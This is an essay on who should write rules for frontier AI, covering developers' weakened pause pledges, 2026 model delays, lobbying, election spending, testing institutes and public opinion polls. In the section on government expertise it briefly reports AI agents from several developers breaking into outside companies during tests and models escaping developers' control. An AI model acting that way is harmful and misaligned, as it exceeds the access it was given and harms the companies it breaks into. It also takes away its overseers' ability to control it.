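A company can also avoid breaking a rule by changing it. In its first safety framework, published in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. In May 2025, shortly before releasing the first model that needed its stricter level of security, Anthropic narrowed that level so that it no longer required protection against some employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. In February 2026, the company dropped the pledge to pause and promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported at the time that under the new version of the framework, Anthropic need not stop if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

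Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, saying it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. It promised to announce any adjustment and to check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, which the reviewers called moving the goalposts.

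Anthropic's reasoning fits the prisoner's dilemma between developers, but it is also a reason not to rely on companies to write the rules. Suppose four developers each promise to keep a safeguard unless a rival goes without it. If a fifth company never had the safeguard, all four can drop it without breaking their promises. A rule binding all five would remove that excuse.

### The pauses of 2026

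Developers have nevertheless held back several times this year. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", though it gave no figure. On 28 September it halted the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers worried about unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

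OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 19 November, when Zvi's *AI #195* mentioned it among the week's new models. Customers therefore waited less than eight weeks after the cancelled launch. OpenAI may have fixed the problem in that time, in which case the pause was not for show and its safety process worked as it should. To know whether OpenAI fixed it, someone outside the company would need to see the same tests run on both models.

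Anthropic's delay of its next model is the most striking case because the company says no incident prompted it. On 30 November Amodei announced that the first stage of training would start in January instead of November, or later if he was not satisfied with progress on safety. The company also paused general releases of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

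Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise is at least weak evidence that the delay hurt the company less than Amodei's account suggests. He calls six weeks substantial in a market where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

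The delay affects only one stage of one model, and it is small compared with the speed of Anthropic's work. METR's researchers examined the company's internal data and estimated that it was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if all work stopped for six weeks, the company would make about as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92.

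In June, when Anthropic first suggested a global mechanism for slowing down, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that he did not think the call was genuine. The delay is some evidence against his view, since Anthropic gave up something without waiting for its rivals. Amodei also writes that the company has given up revenue or part of its lead "at many points", but this is his own account, and nobody outside the company has calculated how much it gave up.

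Within ten months, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause and then delayed its next model without having promised to. Its managers were evidently willing to make some sacrifice for safety, but wanted to decide when. Other people cannot plan around such a decision, because a new chief executive or impatient shareholders could reverse it without breaking any rule. The 2026 pauses are good evidence that some developers will act carefully under pressure, but they do little to show that written rules will make them do so.

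### How companies influence other people's rules

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the interests of the firms they are meant to control. Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts in American AI policy about capture for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts mainly worried that companies would get governments to regulate AI weakly or not at all, or to focus on some goals at the expense of others.

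In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, such as lobbying. Ten mentioned the capture of academics, for instance through research funding, and nine said that companies control what officials know. The views of this small group of experts indicate where to look for capture, but do not measure how much of it there is.

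Lobbying over the EU's AI Act is better documented. In a 2022 document, OpenAI told European officials that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. *Time* obtained the document through a freedom of information request and published it the following year. The final law did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, which was what OpenAI had wanted, though it added separate duties for them. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings about AI between senior Commission officials and outsiders in 2023, and 84 of them were with companies or trade associations.

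European companies lobbied too. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties for general-purpose models with codes of conduct. Mistral had argued for lighter rules, and one of its advisers and shareholders, Cédric O, had been the French minister for digital affairs. The attempt mostly failed, though open-weight models below the systemic-risk threshold got some exemptions. In July 2025 Mistral joined Airbus and dozens of other European firms in asking for a two-year delay to parts of the law. About a week later, Mistral agreed to sign the code of practice.

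The code also changed while the experts writing it were consulting companies. The December 2024 draft required developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The next draft listed this among several risks that they could merely consider. Companies had asked for a shorter list, but the experts may have made the change on its merits. A record of who asked for what, and how the experts replied, would help settle such questions.

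Companies that support regulation also try to soften it. In July 2024 Anthropic told California's legislators it could support SB 1047 if they changed it. Among other things, it wanted them to drop a planned state agency and prevent the state from suing developers before any harm had occurred. The legislators made many of the changes. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but OpenAI still opposed it.

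### The money in the 2026 elections

Most of the AI money in the 2026 elections went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules in place of state ones, raised $125 million from donors including Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Public First Action, which supports stricter oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Meta set up its own super PAC, partly to oppose state AI rules, according to Gold's (2025) *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*.

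The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |

CNBC's earlier count was lower, at about $78.5 million for both sides, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. It used official filings to 20 October, so it left out the last two weeks of the campaign, and it covered only spending on federal candidates.

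Leading the Future's success rate of 85% does not show that its money worked, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. It lost most of its riskier bets, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. The best-known contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, lost it by 39% to 35%, although Public First's side spent about $15 million for him and Leading the Future's network spent about $8 million against him.

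Spending can influence legislators without deciding elections. A member of Congress who saw $8 million spent against Bores may hesitate to sponsor an AI bill. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, says Leading the Future intended that effect. Voters may not realize that the spending is connected to AI. One of the network's first advertisements praised a Texas candidate for promoting American technology investment but, Gold reported, did not directly mention AI.

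The sums are large for a single issue but not for American politics. Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the same elections, and the cryptocurrency industry's main committee spent $166 million. The AI money also funded opposing sides, which is evidence against the common assumption that the industry has one view of regulation. Its influence could still do harm. If OpenAI's president and Anthropic fund the two sides of a debate, legislators may hear little from people who dislike both, such as those who would ban superintelligence or address present harms first.

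### Shutting out rivals, or weakening the rules?

Critics accuse developers of wanting strict rules to shut out competitors, and also of working to weaken rules. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware for *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that he fears governments will let the companies form a "safety cartel". He accepts that many of their safety concerns are genuine. But cheap open-weight models, many of them Chinese, threaten companies that spend enormous sums on development. Mozilla estimated in September that such models were a little over four months behind the best closed American ones. Kristy Loke of King's College London told Tom's Hardware that the timing of the calls for a slowdown was "very suspicious".

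David Sacks accused Anthropic of a similar strategy in October 2025, saying it was using fear to capture regulators. An analysis from Fudan University also argues that Anthropic's emphasis on safety reinforces its market position. The accusers have quite different politics, but some have interests of their own. Sacks was defending an administration that opposed the rules Anthropic wanted, and Chinese institutions have reason to doubt American calls to restrict Chinese AI.

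The two charges lead to different predictions. A developer that wants to shut out rivals should support duties that small or open-weight companies cannot meet, and oppose exemptions for them. A developer that wants weak rules should favour high thresholds, low fines and a federal law that overrides stricter state laws. One that mainly wants safety should accept rules that burden it more than they burden its rivals, and ask for the same things in private as in public.

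On this evidence, developers are not trying very hard to shut out American start-ups. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, which exempts small companies from its heaviest duties, and its own draft federal bill exempts them too. It is more plausible that developers want to shut out Chinese competitors. Amodei supports tighter controls on chip exports, and OpenAI reportedly does too. Such controls would slow Chinese rivals, but someone who sincerely wanted to make an American slowdown safer would also ask for them, so supporting them does not show which motive is stronger.

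Proposals about open-weight models would be more revealing. Developers of these models cannot monitor every user, so a company that wants to make such monitoring a duty should have to explain why testing before release is not enough.

There is more direct evidence that developers weaken rules. OpenAI, in its paper to European officials, and Anthropic, in its letter on SB 1047, both asked for weaker requirements, and the bill Anthropic privately gave members of Congress was weaker than the principles Amodei later published. He may have changed his mind as the risks grew. If so, the promised rewrite of the bill should be much closer to his principles. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements that did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation.

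A company could seek both strict limits on its rivals and light ones on itself. The most useful evidence would be the texts that companies give legislators, with every requested change marked. Governments could publish these texts routinely. At present, the public mostly sees them when a journalist obtains them.

None of this shows that a developer's support makes a rule bad. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* argued in 2023 that not every safety rule is a case of regulatory capture. A law requiring every frontier developer to report incidents might well help Anthropic's reputation, but it would still be worth having if the reports were accurate.

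### Do governments have the expertise?

The American testing institute has about $15 million to spend this year, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Its normal budget is $10 million, and the rest is half of a two-year government loan. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times as much money, which would be a little under $90 million, and more than three times the staff. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares in November, about 5,400 times what the American institute has to spend this year.

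A testing institute needs less money than a developer because it doesn't build frontier models, but it has to compete with developers for staff. If a specialist costs $400,000 a year, $15 million pays for 37 of them and leaves almost nothing for computers. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House committee in July that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector and that the institute could use more resources (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). Representative Jay Obernolte thinks it will eventually need about $100 million a year. His bill provides $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed.

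*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before every release of an advanced model. If 30 models a year needed approval, and each took ten specialists two months, the regulator would need 50 full-time specialists, and more to examine what companies do with models before release. Congress could easily afford this but has not yet paid for it.

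Despite having little money, the American institute has hired good people, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. But no law requires developers or other parts of the government to listen to the institute. In June, the government forced Anthropic's Fable 5 offline. The institute appears to have tested the model days earlier, yet had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety reports on their models from around that time list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American one. The comparison is imperfect because developers choose what to include, but it fits the difference in the institutes' resources.

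The American institute is also losing its independence. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Officials had realised he used to work for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. In June the administration stopped the institute from publishing its assessments of models. In November it still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

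The removal of Burns points to a hiring problem that more money would not solve. Most people who know how to test frontier models have worked for a developer or might want to later. A government that refuses to hire them loses much of the available expertise, but if it hires them freely, its regulators may think like their former colleagues. Financial regulators face the same problem when they hire from banks. The usual remedies are to make officials sell their shares, keep them away from decisions about former employers and make them wait before taking a job in the industry.

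Britain has done better on expertise, but still depends on developers for access to their models. The European Commission can require access, but its powers are too new for outsiders to judge whether it has enough skilled staff to use them well.

Developers' greater knowledge has not prevented serious mistakes. Besides the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, a Meta model hacked another company during a security test because a mistake in the set-up gave it access to the internet. Irregular, an outside testing firm, was running that test, so independent specialists can make the same mistake. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May. According to KTVU, Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

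### How the authors compare

The table applies the same tests to everyone who might write the rules. For governments, keeping their own rules means applying and enforcing them instead of postponing or abandoning them.

| Author | Does it keep its own rules? | Can it resist pressure from developers? | Does it have the expertise and access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Sometimes. They averaged 74% on the 2023 commitments, but four weakened their pledges to pause. **Evidence missing:** what they do but do not publish. | No, since they are the interested party. Rivals and staff sometimes push them toward caution. | The most of any author, but several lost control of models during tests. |
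| US federal government | Policy changes with the president. **Evidence missing:** there is no frontier statute to enforce. | Both sides spent heavily on the midterms. **Evidence missing:** whether this changes votes in Congress. | A skilled but very small institute, with no right of access and little influence. |
| US states | The first frontier laws are less than a year old. **Evidence missing:** a record of enforcement. | New York cut its fines and dropped a ban before its law took effect. | They depend mostly on company reports. **Evidence missing:** how well state staff can check them. |
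| European Union | It postponed the rules for high-risk systems. **Evidence missing:** how it uses its new powers over frontier models. | Companies won some changes to the AI Act but failed to remove its binding duties for general-purpose models. | It has a legal right of access. **Evidence missing:** whether it has enough experts. |
| United Kingdom | It has no general AI statute to keep. | **Evidence missing:** whether reliance on developers' consent softens its findings. | The strongest public testing institute, but developers can refuse access. |
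| Researchers and standards bodies | They cannot enforce their rules, and the European standards came late. | Companies fund research and fill many committee seats. **Evidence missing:** how far this changes the rules. | Strong technical knowledge, but limited access to unreleased models. |
| Licensed private verifiers | **Evidence missing:** California has not yet published its criteria for choosing them. | Developers can withhold future work or access. Random assignment reduced a similar problem among pollution auditors in India. | Some very skilled groups, but too few people. Access depends on developers unless the law requires it. |

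## What the public and experts want

Americans have much clearer views on how soon AI rules should come than on who should write them. In October 2026, 66% wanted more regulation of AI, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans wanted more, as did most frequent AI users.

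Respondents can answer a question like that without weighing trade-offs. They can want more regulation, faster medical research and a lead over China all at once, but legislators often have to choose between them.

### A survey that forces a choice

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal had three features:

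- its purpose, which was either to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen innovation
- its authors, who were either government authorities or technology firms
- its level, which was either national or international

That makes eight possible proposals. A computer picked two of them, and the respondent chose between them and rated each from 1 to 7. Every respondent did this nine times, three each for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. For example, someone might choose between a national safety rule from the government and an international innovation rule from companies. One such choice doesn't show which feature mattered. But over about 128,000 choices, safety and innovation proposals had almost the same mix of authors and levels, so if people chose safety proposals more often, it was because of their purpose.

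People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. That average includes pairs that could not show a preference, because in three-sevenths of them both proposals had the same purpose. Excluding those pairs widens the gap to 21 points (12 ÷ 4/7), so when the purposes differed, people chose safety about 61% of the time.

People preferred rules written by government to rules written by companies, and international rules to national ones, but these preferences were about a quarter as large. By the same calculation, people chose the government's proposal over the companies' only about 53% of the time. The results varied by country.

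| Country | Safety or innovation? | Government or companies? | National or international? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
| China | Leans towards safety | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Leans towards safety | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
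| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

People preferred that governments write the rules for AI in policing and warfare but had no clear preference for AI at work. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people may be more open to private rules where the state is less able to regulate a complex technology, which would fit Brazil and South Africa. They also found that respondents with high incomes, a good education and professional jobs had a stronger preference than others for government-written rules and a weaker one for safety.

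The preference for government authorship is fragile. It was 3 to 4 points stronger in the second and third sets of questions than in the first. The average gap was only about 3 points, so people seem to have started with almost no preference. The preference for safety did not show this pattern.

About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check. The results were slightly stronger among those who passed, so careless answers probably weakened the results rather than producing them. Respondents also chose the first proposal 56% of the time. This did not bias the results, because each feature appeared equally often in both positions, but it shows that many people's views were weakly held.

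Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American emphasis on innovation and self-regulation is at odds with what the public wants, including the American public. Their evidence is good on innovation but much weaker on self-regulation. They also asked about particular uses of AI, not about frontier models, and respondents could not choose independent experts to write the rules.

### How wording changes the answer

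Direct questions produce more lopsided results than the conjoint experiment, in which respondents also had to consider who would write the rule and how far it would reach. In May 2026, 80% of American voters said regulation should put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation, and 19% said the opposite, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). The wording may have favored the first answer, since few people would say they are against the public interest.

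Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% of Americans would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development". The question mentions that drawback but doesn't specify who would write the standards, so supporters of a federal agency and supporters of a private body could both say yes. In the same poll, 69% said it was important for the United States to keep competing with China, according to Elbalad News' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

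Many more Americans appear to support a temporary, conditional halt to AI development than a permanent one. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated", 47% wanted them to slow down, 14% to keep the current pace and 5% to speed up. The same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely. Supporters of prohibition can fairly cite the 30% only as support for a conditional ban like the one in the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*.

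Poll results on fear of extinction are just as sensitive to wording. Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A few weeks later, a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post found that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction could reasonably be very concerned and still not call the risk high.

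The share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast has been steadier. In February, 63% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, 19% that the pace was about right and 2% that it was too slow, while 16% were unsure, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*. In October, 64% said that AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", in an Associated Press-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The share saying "too fast" was nearly the same even though almost nobody in the second poll counted as unsure and AI agents had broken into several companies over the summer. Most Americans had apparently made up their minds about the pace before the summer.

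### Whom do people trust to write the rules?

Two Fox News polls are useful to compare because the same firms ran them in the same way, each with about 1,000 registered voters. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports the first. The table also includes Navigator's question, which offered different choices.

| Poll | What people could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Choose one body to oversee AI | Technology industry 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24%, the president 11%, nobody about 10% |
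| Fox News, May 2026 | Say whether each body should have "a great deal of responsibility" | Technology industry 54%, federal government 51%, state governments 39% |
| Navigator, October 2026 | Pick the three bodies they trusted most to regulate AI | Independent experts 48%, a new federal agency 33%, AI companies 21%, an international organisation 21%, none of them 17% |

In the December Fox poll, 61% of voters chose some part of government, but the technology industry came first because the government vote split three ways. The industry also came first in May, when voters could assign responsibility to several bodies. About half gave a great deal of it to the industry, and about half gave a great deal to the federal government. Lobbyists could cite both results as support for self-regulation, though some voters may have meant only that companies should behave responsibly, which is different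 from letting them write the rules.

Companies did much worse when independent experts were on the list. Navigator is a progressive polling project that also advises on political messaging, so it may have had an interest in the answer. It also asked its question after the summer's break-ins. Still, the result suggests that many people who pick the industry want someone who understands the technology and would prefer an independent expert. None of these comparisons properly tests the effect of wording, because nobody randomly assigned people to different versions of the question.

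Many Americans would give the job to institutions they don't expect to do it well. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In May, two-thirds thought government policy would probably or certainly not ensure the appropriate use of AI, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). People with these doubts may still want strict rules, since they may prefer a regulator they distrust to none.

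People in other countries often trust governments they already like. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) covers 12 mostly middle-income countries, where a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI effectively, 35% the United States and 34% the EU. A year earlier, in a different group of 25 countries, the EU came first and China last. The change in the countries surveyed probably explains much of the difference, because people in middle-income countries tend to view China more favourably. In Peru, 57% of people with a positive view of China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26% of those with a negative view, so these figures are poor evidence about whose rules work best.

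### Did AI change votes in the midterms?

Like NBC's exit poll, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. Polls that asked stricter questions found smaller shares. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI "very important" to their vote, which put it 11th of 16 issues. In Navigator's October poll, 21% placed AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. Infobae's *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (2026) reported that fewer than 1% named AI or data centres as the most important issue in their vote in a September poll by the New York Times and Siena University.

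That last figure is 11 people out of more than 1,500, according to El País' *La influencia de la IA en las elecciones de Estados Unidos*. If all 11 had switched parties because of AI, the gap between the parties would have moved by about 1.5 percentage points, since each switch takes a vote from one side and adds one to the other. That could decide a close race, but it would not explain the Democrats' 86-seat margin in the House.

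However, the share of people in Navigator's polls who put AI among their top five issues rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October. The September poll ran from the 8th to the 13th, just as Amodei published his essay on slowing down. An October Gallup poll still ranked AI and data centres 10th of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). Cato opposes most AI regulation, but its interpretation is consistent with the other polls.

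An issue can change votes only if voters think the parties differ on it. In the September poll, 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more. El País points out that only 82% had a view, compared with 97% on immigration. Cato reports that voters who called AI and data centres a major factor were more likely to support Democrats in several states. But Democrats were already more worried about AI than Republicans, so many of these voters would probably have supported Democrats anyway.

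The September poll also shows that little of the opposition to data centres comes from distrust of AI itself. Of the 61% of voters who opposed building them, almost a third cited climate change and only 18% mentioned a general distrust of AI. Those who mentioned distrust make up about 11% of all voters.

Opinion can still affect policy without deciding elections, because politicians and donors try to anticipate it. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), citing an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the two biggest networks of AI super PACs spent $50.7 million on the primaries, but that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The Intercept's reporter thought the networks had cut back once the public's hostility to AI became clear. The networks may also have favored primaries because money has more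 influence when fewer people vote.

### What AI researchers want

More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed July's statement on pacing AI development, but signatories are self-selected and may not represent their colleagues. Survey researchers at least know how many people did not answer.

In 2024, Pew ran matched surveys of 5,410 American adults from its regular panel and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. It published the results in 2025 in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. Pew found the experts through lists of authors and speakers at AI conferences, and did not claim that those who replied represented all experts. The public sample has a weakness too, because although most panel members answer when Pew contacts them, only about 3% of the people it originally approached take part in a typical survey. Pew adjusts the results so that respondents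 match the population in characteristics such as age and education.

| View | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| The government is more likely to regulate AI too little than too much | 58% | 56% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |
| Little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

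Experts were more than three times as likely as the public to expect AI to be good for the country, yet the two groups had similar views on regulation. This counts against the idea that people want rules only because they don't understand the technology. Views differed more between experts with different types of employer. About 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those who worked for companies.

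The public has become more worried about AI since Pew began asking about it. In June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Experts may have changed their minds too, but the 2024 survey was too early to measure their reaction to the events of 2026.

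AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, ran a larger survey of researchers in autumn 2023. It invited everyone who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 people, or about 15%, replied. About 70% of those who answered the question on AI safety research wanted society to give it more priority. Researchers disagreed about speed. About 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose faster progress. The public is much more united on speed, although the polls used different questions.

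A low response rate can distort results like these. Suppose half of all researchers are worried about AI, and 20% of them reply to a survey, but only 10% of the others do. The overall response rate is then 15%, and two-thirds of the respondents are worried.

AI Impacts also showed that wording affects experts' answers. It asked one randomly chosen group how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. It asked another group how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%, even though one way for AI to cause the outcome cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Describing how a disaster might happen probably made it easier to imagine. Because the survey assigned the questions at random, this is better evidence of a wording effect than any of the pairs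 of public polls. Since wording can change the answers this much, a legislator should not treat either number as a measurement of the danger.

The best-known survey on whom researchers trust dates from autumn 2019, when Baobao Zhang and colleagues questioned 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, with a response rate of 17%. The researchers trusted scientific and international organisations most to shape AI in the public interest. They had moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little in Facebook, Chinese companies and national militaries. In a 2018 survey, by contrast, the American public trusted university researchers and the US military most, with about half expressing confidence in each. OpenAI had no commercial product in 2019, so that year's survey is a poor guide to what researchers think of frontier developers today. But the 2019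 researchers' trust in scientific organisations does resemble the public's preference for independent experts in 2026.

### Letting the public write the rules

Some people think governments should let the public help write the rules instead of only asking for its opinion. Isabelle Freiling of the University of Utah told KSL that AI harms some groups more than others, "so the public needs to have a say". Polls are a crude way to give the public a say because respondents have a few seconds to answer and never hear the arguments.

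A citizens' assembly is meant to solve this problem. Organisers invite people at random, then choose among the volunteers so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and other characteristics. Over several weekends, the members hear from experts and campaigners, question them, discuss the subject in small groups and vote on recommendations. An assembly can represent people who never answer consultations or go to public meetings. But the organisers decide which experts to invite, and people who give up several weekends may differ from those who decline.

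Whether an assembly matters depends mostly on what politicians do with its advice. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion in 2017. The government called a referendum, and about two-thirds of voters agreed. France's climate convention of 150 citizens produced 149 proposals in 2020. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but the government weakened or dropped many of them. The members later gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

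Assemblies on AI have had less influence. When governments met at Bletchley in 2023, Connected by Data, a British campaign group, brought together 11 randomly chosen people to follow a series of public events around the summit. Their recommendations included giving citizens a central role in governing AI, but no government had agreed to respond. Belgium convened a panel of 60 people in early 2024 while it held the presidency of the EU's Council. By then negotiators had settled the AI Act, so the panel could influence only later policy.

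Anthropic tried a different method in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies public participation. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles for how they should behave, and its staff had written the existing one. The two organisations asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft an alternative. Participants used an online tool called Polis to vote on other people's statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The software grouped people who voted alike and looked for statements that every group supported, which kept larger groups from outvoting smaller ones.

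The public's constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's. It put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic trained a small model on each version. The two models did about equally well on language and math tests, but the one trained on the public's version showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability.

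Anthropic had not promised to use the result. It later added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, but the participants had no way to make the company adopt the others. Anthropic and its partner had chosen the participants, removed some of their statements and rewritten others as instructions for a model. The rules were about how a chatbot should answer questions, a much narrower subject than when a developer must stop training. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each that year to test ways of collecting public views on AI, and said in advance that the results would not be binding.

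The residents who reviewed recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976 had more influence. Their panel, which included a nurse, an engineer and a former mayor, listened to scientists on both sides for several months, then recommended that the experiments go ahead with some precautions beyond the national guidelines. The city council made the recommendations law in February 1977, so Harvard and MIT had to obey them.

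The panel succeeded partly because the council already had the power to stop the experiments and the two old universities could not easily move. A frontier developer, however, could train its next model in another state or country. A public panel on AI would need the backing of a government whose authority developers could not easily avoid by moving, and a promise to act on its recommendations or explain publicly why not.
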